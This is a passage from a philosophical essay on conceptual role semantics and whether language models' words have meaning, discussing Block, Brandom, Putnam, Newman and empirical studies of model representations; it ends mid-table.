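Harman describes these rules as dispositions that other considerations can override. For example, an author may believe each sentence in a book but not that all of them are true, because most long books contain a mistake somewhere.

Not every pair of rules produces a meaning. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose rules let one infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". Together, these rules let one infer any sentence from any other, such as "grass is not green" from "grass is green". Nuel Belnap replied that a new connective has a meaning only if its rules yield no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. This test is sensible for logic but too strict for science. Newton's term "force" has a meaning, even though it let astronomers derive many new conclusions about where the planets would be.

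Block's favourite example is scientific terms. He recalls that in his first physics course he learned how the new terms related to each other and to some old ones, and how to get the right numbers, but never learned definitions of the new terms in words he already knew. In f = ma, for example, a force of 6 newtons gives a 2-kilogram body an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A student who knows any two of these numbers can work out the third, and knows that the same force will accelerate a body of twice the mass half as much. Acceleration can be defined in familiar terms, as the rate at which velocity changes, but it seems that a student has to learn "force" and "mass" together.

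The equation alone does not settle what its terms mean. "Voltage equals current times resistance" has the same form, so someone who had learned only to multiply two quantities to get a third would not know whether the subject was motion or electricity. To tell these apart, the student also needs links to words they already know, such as "push" and "heavy", and to things people can see and feel.

If people can learn words in this way, they don't need to be born with an equivalent of almost every word, including "zipper". The philosopher Jerry Fodor once concluded that they must be, because he thought that learning a word means finding a definition for it in terms one already has, and that very few words have such definitions. Block replies that someone can learn to use a word without ever having a definition.

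Frank Ramsey devised a method in the 1920s for stating a theory without its special vocabulary, and David Lewis later used it to define a whole group of terms at once. Write the theory as one long sentence, T, containing new terms t₁ to tₙ and older terms o₁ to oₘ. Then replace each new term with a variable and say that something fills each place:

Theory: T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

Ramsey sentence: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ; o₁, …, oₘ)

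"∃x" means "there is something, x, such that". Lewis defined each new term as referring to whatever fills its place, provided that only one set of things fills all the places.

A simplified version of Gregor Mendel's theory of peas might read: "Every pea gets one colour factor from each parent. A pea with at least one Y factor is yellow, and a pea with two G factors is green." Its Ramsey sentence is: "There are two kinds of thing, x and y, such that every pea gets one thing of either kind from each parent, a pea with at least one x is yellow, and a pea with two ys is green." "Y factor" then refers to whatever fills the x place. Mendel did not know what that was, but biologists later discovered it was a stretch of DNA.

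Block also uses genes to answer the objection that roles cannot explain behaviour if they are partly defined by it. Geneticists identified genes by their effects, but their explanations were not empty, because a gene has more than one effect and biologists can also identify it chemically. The sickle-cell gene, for example, causes anaemia in people with two copies and protects people with one copy against malaria.

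Ramsey's method has limits. If nothing fills the places, as with the old chemical theory of phlogiston, the terms refer to nothing. If several sets of things fill them, the theory doesn't determine which set the terms refer to. The method also relies on words like "pea" and "yellow" keeping their ordinary meanings. Replacing those words with variables too would leave only a pattern, and it is much harder to say whether a pattern could determine what anything is about.

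### Twin Earth and how far a role reaches

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. Someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth reason in the same way with the word "water", but she is thinking about H₂O and her double is thinking about XYZ. If what a thought refers to is part of its content, two people's thoughts can play the same role inside their heads and still differ in content.

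Block responds with a two-factor theory. One factor is a short-arm role, which stops at the skin. The other is reference, which some other theory has to explain, perhaps in terms of causes. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same reference but different roles. The two uses of "water" share a role but differ in reference. Block wants to keep the shared role because it explains what people do. If the doubles' trousers catch fire beside a pool of what each calls "water", both will jump in for the same reason.

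Block reports that Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and whether a sentence could have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. In 1997 Block answered that nothing in the theory rules this out, and that his opponents face the same question. His 1986 paper gives a better answer, that a word's role determines how its reference gets fixed, though not what the reference is. For example, people would go on using "Moses" for the same man even if he turned out to be an Egyptian fig merchant who had made up the burning bush. That is a fact about how names work in their thinking. If "water" works as a name for whatever stuff is in the thinker's surroundings, its role limits which truth conditions a sentence containing it can have.

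Harman prefers a single factor, a long-armed conceptual role that extends to the things a thinker perceives and acts on. The concept of red, for example, depends partly on seeing red objects. The doubles' words then have different roles because they connect to different liquids. But suppose an astronaut from Earth splashes down in an ocean of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water". Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he has to say that the word's meaning depends on the liquid it normally connects to. To explain how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, he also includes the word's role in the minds of experts.

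Block objects that Harman is rebuilding a theory of reference under another name. Harman's long-arm role consists of Block's short-arm role, which stops at the skin, plus reference. Block is probably right that the two versions differ little, since both need a connection to the world that goes beyond anything inside the thinker.

Block's short-arm roles start with stimulation of the sense organs and end with movement. Some philosophers have in mind a narrower version that counts only the links between sentences. Fodor's best-known objection is to something close to this narrower version. He argues that if the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library, the sentence would be about a library book and not about Napoleon. Block can reply that the reference factor makes the sentence about Napoleon, but that concedes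 that the links between sentences do not.

### Roles as social norms

Harman and Block describe roles in terms of what thinkers do or tend to do, which makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. In Block's version of a problem from Saul Kripke, two people both write "57 + 65 = 5". One means addition and is wrong, while the other is right because they use "+" for a function that gives 5 here and matches addition everywhere else. If the two would also react in the same way to every correction, their dispositions do not determine what either of them means.

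Robert Brandom's version of the theory replaces dispositions with norms. Meaning depends on which inferences a speaker ought to make or may make, whether or not they would make them. Someone who says "the ball is red" takes on a commitment to "the ball is coloured", even if that never occurs to them, and loses any entitlement to "the ball is green all over". Other people can ask for reasons, and speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements much as players keep score. Someone who means addition by "+" is committed to the answer 122, even if they are strongly inclined to write 5.

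It is hard to say where these norms come from. If they come only from a community's habits of correcting people, then the whole community's habits might be mistaken, and Kripke's problem returns. Brandom avoids this by not trying to reduce norms to anything else, but accepting his account means giving up Block's hope of explaining meaning in purely causal terms.

Another objection applies to Brandom as well as Block. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Timothy Williamson's point about "Boche", an old insult for Germans. On one account, the word's role is to lead people to infer "cruel" from "German". Most people neither make that inference nor think anyone should, yet they understand the word. A defender could reply that understanding "Boche" only requires knowing which inferences its users treat as allowed. But then understanding a word involves more than being prepared to reason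 with it.

### Which inferences count

If every inference counts towards meaning, someone who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" means something different by "tiger" than someone who doesn't. Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that no two people would then share a concept, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. People could not even change their minds, because the sentence they now reject would no longer mean what it meant when they accepted it.

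The alternative is to count only some inferences, such as the one from "tiger" to "animal". Traditionally these would be the analytic ones, which are valid because of meaning alone. Fodor and Lepore point out that it is circular to explain meaning by inferences that are valid because of meaning. They also point out that most philosophers think W. V. Quine showed there was no principled way to pick these inferences out. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, adds that there are not enough of them. For example, cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, but these truths don't distinguish cats from dogs, apart from using different words.

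Christopher Peacocke and Paul Horwich each draw the line without mentioning meaning. Peacocke picks out the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without needing a further reason, and Horwich picks out the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Peacocke's proposal gives the right rules for "and", but which rules it gives for "tiger" is much less clear. Fodor and Lepore also admit that going from "there is no principled line" to "everything counts" is a slippery-slope argument, and such arguments often reach false conclusions from true premises.

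Block's preferred reply is to ask how similar two people's concepts are instead of whether they are the same, much as decision theorists replaced all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. Two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous, but agree on thousands of other inferences, have very similar concepts, and that may be all they need in order to disagree. Fodor and Lepore reply that nobody has any idea how to work out this similarity. Counting shared inferences also seems to require already knowing that one person's "animal" is the same concept as another's. This problem is serious for any method that matches inferences one by one, but less so for a method that compares whole patterns, much as someone might recognise a familiar metro map with the station names removed.

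### Phrases and their parts

People understand sentences they have never heard before, apparently because the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argue that roles do not combine like this, so meanings cannot be roles. A farmer might believe that there are 1,000 cows in the district, that 10 of them are brown, and that 9 of those 10 are dangerous but no other cows are. The farmer might also believe that brown things are hardly ever dangerous. Given these beliefs, the probability that a cow is dangerous is 0.9%, but for a brown cow it is 90%. The farmer would therefore infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone.

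Block's 1993 reply uses rattling snakes. If the role of "snake" includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling", then the role of "rattling snake" does follow from the roles of its parts. He makes this exact by defining the role of a sentence S as a pair, and the role of a word w as the set of those pairs for every sentence that contains it:

role(S) = ⟨inferences to S, inferences from S⟩

role(w) = {role(S) : S contains w}

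The role of any sentence is now contained in the roles of its words, so the theory can count every inference without contradicting the principle that meanings combine. But it does this by putting every sentence about snakes, including those nobody has ever thought of, into the role of "snake". Someone who had to learn the word that way would need the sentences first. Block accepts that a separate psychological theory has to explain how people represent words and build new sentences from them. Fodor and Lepore wanted the principle to explain this, so their objection still has some force on this point.

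### Which versions the objections damage

Twin Earth refutes the claim that a short-arm role is the whole of content. Two-factor and long-arm theories avoid this objection only because they add something outside the thinker. Brandom's norms do not answer it unless they also involve the liquid itself, since people on both planets could have followed the same rules for "water" before anyone knew any chemistry.

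The problem of mistakes is worst for theories based on dispositions, and it is the main reason to prefer Brandom's theory, which is based on norms. But norms don't solve the problem of sharing concepts, because people also disagree about which inferences are correct. That problem is most serious for theories that count every inference and require people to mean exactly the same thing. A theory that requires only similar meanings can avoid it if someone finds a good measure of similarity. The argument about brown cows is a problem for theories that count every inference, at least as explanations of how people understand new sentences. It doesn't apply to theories that count only some inferences, but their defenders have to say which ones.

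Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models can have meaning because of conceptual roles. The evidence they need depends on the version of conceptual role semantics. Evidence about how a model's internal states affect one another bears directly on short-arm roles. A long-arm or two-factor theory also requires a connection to the things the words are about, and Brandom's theory requires that the model be able to take on commitments.

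## The case that language models have conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answered Bender and Koller with conceptual role semantics. They agree that a system trained on text has never come across a coconut, but they deny that this makes its words meaningless. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reference does not determine meaning.
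2. Meaning comes mainly from conceptual role.
3. Conceptual roles are relations among a system's internal states.
4. Human conceptual roles helped to produce the text that people write, so text contains clues to them.
5. Language models have recovered some of these roles from text.

They conclude that language models probably already share the foundation of how human concepts get their meaning.

### From postage stamps to internal states

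In support of the first step, Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point at. People can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" that nobody has made, and can work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" is hard to explain by its referents. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Someone who knows the term can recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before.

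These examples refute the view that a word's meaning is just the things it refers to. They are a weaker objection to Bender and Koller, whose definition of meaning already covers talk of made-up worlds. It also matters that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" by combining "aphid" and "accordion", which do refer to things.

The second step explains the stamp example. A stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill add that a person with the right relations can work out what a word refers to. That is plausible for stamps, but the person in the example can already recognise letters and money.

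For the fourth step, they compare text to the moon's movements. People can infer a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them. They also cite mathematical results about recovering a whole system from measurements of a single quantity. For example, two photographs of a pendulum taken in quick succession show which way it is swinging, though one alone does not. In some more complicated systems, a long record of one quantity is enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Text is much messier than a pendulum, and Piantadosi and Hill use these results only to show that it is hard to guess what a learner could infer from text.

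They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, and that models fall short of people in abstract reasoning and in knowing the goals behind what people say. They think developers can fill these gaps gradually. Similarly, "water" already meant something before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched its role.

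They also think that models have a kind of communicative intent. If a sentence comes from internal states that have conceptual roles, it expresses whatever those states mean. They think large models probably also plan, implicitly, what a sentence will achieve, but they offered little direct evidence for this in 2022.

### What training data cannot settle

If conceptual roles are relations among internal states, then nobody can find out what a model means just by looking at its architecture, training data or training objective. We therefore can't conclude that a model means nothing from the fact that it was trained only to predict words, or that it understands most things from the fact that it was trained on most of the internet.

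Researchers can sometimes tell from the training data that a model lacks a conceptual role. For example, a model trained only on books from before 1900 has no concept of a transistor. But to find out which of the roles available in the data a particular model has learned, they have to examine the model itself.

### Colour words and colour perception

One way to do this is to compare distances. Researchers cannot match a word's vector to a colour number by number, because the vector has hundreds of entries and colour spaces usually have three. They can check whether colours that look alike to people also have similar vectors. The distances in this table are invented:

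| Pair | Distance in human perception | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 20 | 0.3 |
| green and blue | 50 | 0.4 |
| orange and green | 60 | 0.7 |
| red and green | 80 | 0.6 |
| red and blue | 90 | 0.5 |
| orange and blue | 100 | 0.8 |

The units differ, so only the order matters. For any two rows, the columns either agree or disagree about which distance is larger. Six rows give 15 such comparisons, and here the columns agree on 12. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two orderings match, is:

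τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons = (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6

It is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The general method is called representational similarity analysis.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied it to 18 common English colour terms. For human perception, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. In a colour space where distances correspond to visible differences, they placed each term at the average position of the chips people gave that name. For the models, they took vectors from BERT and two similar systems trained only on text, and averaged each term's vectors across sentences of the form "the skirt is violet".

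BERT's best layer reached a τ of 0.24 with these sentences and 0.26 with random sentences from the web. A τ of 0.26 means that the two orders agree on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. The match was mostly between broad groups of colours. For example, "violet" was near "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" in both spaces. The order within groups did not consistently match.

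This result is weaker than Piantadosi and Hill suggest when they cite the study as showing that a model can recover the "key geometry of color space". It also isn't specific to language models. Abdou and colleagues got 0.23 from fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, and up to 0.17 from simple counts of which words occur near each other. Simple methods can therefore find some of the structure of colour in text, and BERT found only a little more than fastText did.

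Colour may be an especially hard case. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare a language model to someone blind from birth who has learned from other people what animals look like. That person's knowledge mostly matches sighted people's but differs on colour. They conclude that text contains the relations among words but not the perceptual content that a listener's senses supply.

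### Learning directions from a few examples

If a model has the right relations, it should need only a few examples to connect a whole group of words to something new. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with GPT-3 and four smaller models, all trained only on text. They wrote grids of 0s with a single 1 and labelled each by the position of the 1, such as "northeast". After showing a model labelled grids for north, east and northeast, they asked it to label grids for south, west and southwest. They also gave the model the numerical codes and names of 63 colours, most of them similar shades, and then tested it on other colours.

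A model might have seen such codes and labels during training, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole arrangement, so that the label "north" meant east, "east" meant south, and so on. Someone lost in the woods who is wrongly told that east is north will infer that west is south. A model that relies on relations should do equally well in the rotated world, while one that remembers the usual labels should do worse. As another control, they assigned the labels at random, which destroys the relations.

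GPT-3 gave these percentages of correct first answers for concepts it had not been shown:

| Domain | Original | Rotated | Random labels | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

Rotation made almost no difference to the scores, while random labels cut them by half or more. This is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations among the words. The smaller models mostly did no better than guessing on directions. Even counting mistakes such as "wine" for dark red, 98% of GPT-3's answers were words from the right domain.

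The scores are still low, and the scoring for colours was generous, because "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The "world" was also more text, made up of grids and number codes. The experiment shows that a model can fit relations it learned from text to a new set of positions after seeing a few examples, as Julian Michael's octopus did when it worked out "lavender" on the beach.

### Translation without a dictionary

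In these colour and direction studies, the researchers already knew which vector or label went with which colour or direction. Comparing the roles of two people's concepts also seemed to require knowing in advance which concepts matched. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched two models' vectors without knowing any of the pairs beforehand.

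They used embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two such models usually give the same passage completely different numbers. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, so it never saw a matching pair. Training pushed the translator towards three goals:

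- Translated vectors should be statistically indistinguishable from the second model's real ones.
- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Distances between passages should stay the same.

To test a translator, the researchers gave it a vector for a new passage and checked which of 8,192 vectors from the second model was closest to the translation. When the models had different underlying networks, the closest vector was the correct one between 82% and 100% of the time. When the models shared an underlying network, the vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation, so those results provide little evidence about the translator.

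The method is fragile. Jha and colleagues had to train from several starting points and keep the best result. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy fell to 1%. On medical records, whose vocabulary differs from that of the training passages, translators between different kinds of network were right 1% to 60% of the time. Accuracy in translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from 0% to 72%.

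Even so, the method shows that whole patterns can be matched without being told which parts correspond. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, because both models learned from text, and the translator connected their two sets of relations to each other but not to the world.

### Whether all models converge on one structure

A bolder claim would also connect conceptual roles to the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks get better, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are both shadows of the same events.

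They show how this could happen in a simplified world. Some networks learn vectors f such that the similarity of two observations a and b reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

Here c is a constant. If monkeys appear in 1% of scenes but in 10% of the scenes that contain bananas, the logarithm for that pair is log 10. If each event produced exactly one image and one sentence, these frequencies would be the same for images and text, and networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues admit that real language is not like this. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence about an eclipse leaves out most of what people see.

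They then measured convergence on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used an image model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. The lists tended to overlap more for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about one shared item in every ten pairs of lists.

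Several studies in 2026 re-examined this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because their vectors have more entries and they have more layers to search for the best match. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired images and captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to image models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity by comparing lists of nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are.

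When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the image model can pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

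The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that shared structure can be global even if distances differ. It tests this with networks that join all the items using the shortest total length of links. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the links shared by image and language models join items to their nearest neighbours, so the test mostly repeats the earlier measure. They also find that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend when researchers pick the best-matching layers, so convergence on overall distances remains possible. They attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the larger collection, where the ten nearest neighbours are much closer and agreement is a stricter test.

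Piantadosi and Hill's argument requires only that models have relations roughly like those among human concepts. Agreement on broad categories supports this, but not the full hypothesis that text and images lead to the same concepts.

### Whether similar vectors amount to a conceptual role

All these experiments except Patel and Pavlick's measure similarity, whereas Block's conceptual roles are mainly inferential. Similarity is symmetric, so "cat" is exactly as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "cat". Inference often runs in only one direction, as when "Felix is a cat" implies "Felix is an animal" but not the reverse. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also have similar vectors because they occur in many of the same sentences, although something hot is not cold.

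A table of similarities therefore cannot be a conceptual role in Block's sense. It can be evidence of one, because later layers of a model might use the differences between "cat" and "animal" to draw the right conclusions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a similar point about Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. Similar geometry shows that two systems organise information in similar ways, but what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

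Piantadosi and Hill's own account of symbols fits Block better than most of their evidence does. Like Harman, they define "and" by how it interacts with other symbols, and they borrow a method from logic that builds such symbols from operations. Let TRUE be the operation "take the first of two things" and FALSE "take the second". Then define:

AND(p, q) = p applied to the pair (q, FALSE)

If p is TRUE, this gives the first item, q, and if p is FALSE, it gives the second, FALSE. The result is TRUE only when both p and q are TRUE, which is what "and" requires. Piantadosi and Hill propose that neural networks may learn concepts in this way. That would be a real conceptual role, but a table of distances could not show that a network had one.

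### Defining a concept and using it

A more direct test is whether a model that can define a concept also draws the right consequences from it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

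Some of these failures reflect a lack of skill, as when a person knows what a sonnet is but can't write one. But the models also failed to recognise examples of concepts they had just defined, which is harder to attribute to a lack of skill. On an inferential theory, someone who can recite a definition but can't tell what falls under it has only part of the concept. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results do not show how today's models would do.

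Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish tests of whether a system picks out the right objects from tests of whether it makes the right inferences or follows the right social norms. A system can pass one and fail another. In a small simulated world, their agent interpreted individual words accurately but failed on a new combination of them, even though combining its own interpretations by the stated rule would have given the right answer. A test of single words would not have revealed this failure.

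### Mathematics as a test

Conceptual roles are most likely to account for all of a term's meaning in mathematics. Nobody has seen an infinite set, so a language model's inability to see is no disadvantage there. Mathematicians do have the advantage of having counted things and drawn shapes, but they can rely on that experience in a valid proof only if they state it as assumptions.

A simple example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. If a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n), which is also even. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step against fixed rules, will accept this proof and reject one that goes from the same assumptions to a + b = 2mn. Its check doesn't depend on whether the proof sounds right, whereas a reader might see sense in a vague essay, as the islander did in the octopus's "Cool idea,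 great job!"

By 2026, AI systems had settled conjectures that had been open for decades and written computer-checked proofs of major theorems. Luck cannot explain this, because even ten plausible options at each step of a 100-step proof would allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A system that finds long proofs must be choosing steps in a way that depends on what the definitions allow. This is much better evidence of inferential roles than a correct definition or a τ of 0.26.

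The evidence from formal proofs has limits. A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Translating ordinary mathematics into formal language also requires a grasp of the ordinary concepts, and people have to check the translation. Successful systems often try many approaches and use the proof assistant to discard bad ones, so the inferential role may belong to the whole system and not to the language model alone. Developers have also trained many current models by rewarding correct answers, so their success does not show what a model can learn from text prediction alone.

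Success in mathematics also does not extend to every other concept. The concept "even" may have no content beyond its role in proofs and calculations, but most people who have the concept of a tiger could also recognise one.

### Whether models only mirror human meaning

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), the philosopher Lisa Titus objects to any attempt to find meaning in statistics about words. People choose words because of what they mean, so patterns of meaning show up in which words occur together, and a model that reproduces those patterns will seem to understand. Titus argues that the statistics are enough to explain the model's behaviour and give no reason to think that meaning plays any part in producing it.

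Text contains traces of how humans perceive colour, and fastText captured them almost as well as BERT did, though few people would say that fastText understands colour. This is a good objection to treating similarity scores as proof of understanding.

The objection is less convincing against the theory itself, because "it uses statistics" and "it has conceptual roles" need not be competing explanations. A model can learn from statistics and, as a result, have states that work together in the way conceptual roles require. Whether a simulation reproduces the real thing also depends on what is simulated. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm gets nobody wet. If meaning consists in how states interact in reasoning, then a system that reproduces those interactions has meaning, not just an imitation of it.

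That reply works only if the model's internal states interact in this way. A program could produce some of the same sentences from a large table of stored phrases, and Titus would be right about that program. To tell whether a model differs from such a program, researchers have to change the model's internal states and see whether its conclusions change accordingly.

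## Whether internal relations can fix what a model's states are about

Ramsey's method defines a theory's new words using older words whose meanings are already settled. A conceptual role consisting only of relations inside a system has no such words to rely on. If each of a language model's states gets its content only from its relations to the others, then the states together form a pattern that can fit many different subjects.

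### Relabelling the compass

Suppose a researcher wants to match a model's four internal states to north, east, south and west, but knows only which states stand in the relation that plays the part of "next to". On a compass, north and south are each next to east and west, but not to each other. Of the 24 ways to match the states to the directions, eight keep these facts, because the researcher can start from any of the four directions and go round the compass either way.

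Adding the relation "clockwise from" rules out the four matchings that go round the wrong way. The other four are rotations, like the one in Patel and Pavlick's test of GPT-3. One more fact, that the sun rises in the east, leaves a single matching:

| Facts the matching has to keep | Matchings left |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| "Next to" | 8 |
| "Next to" and "clockwise from" | 4 |
| Both relations, and where the sun rises | 1 |

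Without "clockwise from", the sunrise would still leave two matchings, because north and south could swap places.

Enough structure seems able to settle what the states are about here because the researcher assumed from the start that they were about compass directions. The four seasons fit the same structure if "next to" becomes "adjoins in the calendar", "clockwise from" becomes "comes straight after", and "the sun rises there" becomes "has the longest days". East then corresponds to summer and south to autumn.

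If the researcher may choose the relations freely, the four objects need have nothing to do with each other. Take Napoleon, the moon, a teapot and the number 7, in that order. Let "clockwise from" hold between the moon and Napoleon, the teapot and the moon, 7 and the teapot, and Napoleon and 7. Let "next to" hold between the same pairs in either order, and let "the sun rises there" be true of the moon alone. Every fact in the table now has a counterpart among these objects. More facts would not help, because each new word can have a new interpretation to suit. In general, if f matches the old objects one-to-one with new ones, then for any relation R among the old objects there is a relation R* among the new ones such that:

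R*(f(x), f(y)) if and only if R(x, y)

### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning how things relate to each other but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves almost nothing to know. If all we can say is that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, the same is true of any collection of things, "provided there are the right number of them". Yet scientists needed evidence to settle questions such as whether matter consists of atoms.

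Russell conceded Newman's point at once. In a letter quoted by Demopoulos and Friedman in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, he told Newman that his own claims were "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He added that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had assumed that perceptions and physical events are next to each other in the same space and time.

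The same objection applies to a language model. If someone says only that some relations in the world mirror those among the model's vectors, they have said no more than that the world contains enough things.

Newman anticipated the objection that the relation between Napoleon and the moon is fake because it is only a list of pairs. He takes four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a pattern in which the first is linked to each of the others but the others are not linked to one another. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this pattern, and it is not just a list. So the defender has to say that some genuine relations are trivial and others important. Newman thought it absurd to count "importance" among the basic features of the world.

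Structural claims can also be read more modestly. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes claiming that relations with a certain structure exist, which only tells us how many things there are, from knowing the structure of the relations between objects without knowing which objects they are. The second kind of knowledge is far from trivial. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) likewise defends Russell by arguing that structural claims can be informative, and suggests that they may be the most we can hope for. But a structural description can be informative without fixing what it is about, just as a metro map without names is informative but does not identify the city.

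### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam applied the same idea to a whole language. Pair each cat with a different cherry, and let π be the operation that swaps every cat with its cherry and leaves everything else alone. Now reinterpret the language. Each name refers to what π gives for its old referent, and each predicate applies to what π gives for the things it used to apply to. "Felix" now refers to a cherry, and "cat" applies to cherries. The sentence "Felix is a cat" keeps its truth value:

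π(Felix) is in {π(x) : x is a cat} if and only if Felix is a cat

Relations can be reinterpreted in the same way. If Felix is asleep on a mat, then Felix's cherry stands in the reinterpreted relation "asleep on" to that mat. Since "and", "not" and "every" work as before, every sentence keeps its truth value, however complicated it is. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, traces this version to the appendix of Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Demopoulos and Friedman point out that Putnam extends the result to every possible world, so asking which sentences would have been true if things had been different doesn't help settle what the words refer to.

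The argument so far is undisputed mathematics. It shows that many assignments of referents make all the same sentences true. To conclude that nothing fixes reference, we also need the premise that only the truth of the sentences constrains what the words refer to.

The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam always answered that this was "just more theory". The sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" is also part of the language, so we can reinterpret "cause" to make the sentence true of cherries.

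Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks that this answer misreads the proposal, which was that the referents of "cat" have to be the actual causes, not that a sentence about causes has to come out true. That requirement can hold whatever the word "cause" refers to. Lewis admits that a sceptic can go on asking what the words of each reply refer to, and that nobody can win that argument by the sceptic's rules, but a reply can still be correct without winning.

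I think Lewis is right, and Putnam did not believe that reference was undetermined either. He used the argument against a form of realism that he thought implied it was. But Lewis's reply requires something besides the sentences and their relations to constrain reference. Someone who holds that internal relations alone determine content cannot use this reply, because they have already accepted the premise that Putnam needs.

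### An electrical panel that obeys the rules for "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar problem about logical words. They grant that the introduction and elimination rules give the right account of "and", and that a language model's inputs and outputs obey them, but they object that the rules contain blanks. An AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high, follows the truth table for "and". But its highs and lows might stand for anything with two states, or for nothing, as in an electrical panel. So a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if whatever fills the blanks can be true or false.

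The gate doesn't even settle which logical word it would express. If high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If high voltage stands for "false", the same gate computes "or":

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false and false: false | true or true: true |
| low, high | low | false and true: false | true or false: true |
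| high, low | low | true and false: false | false or true: true |
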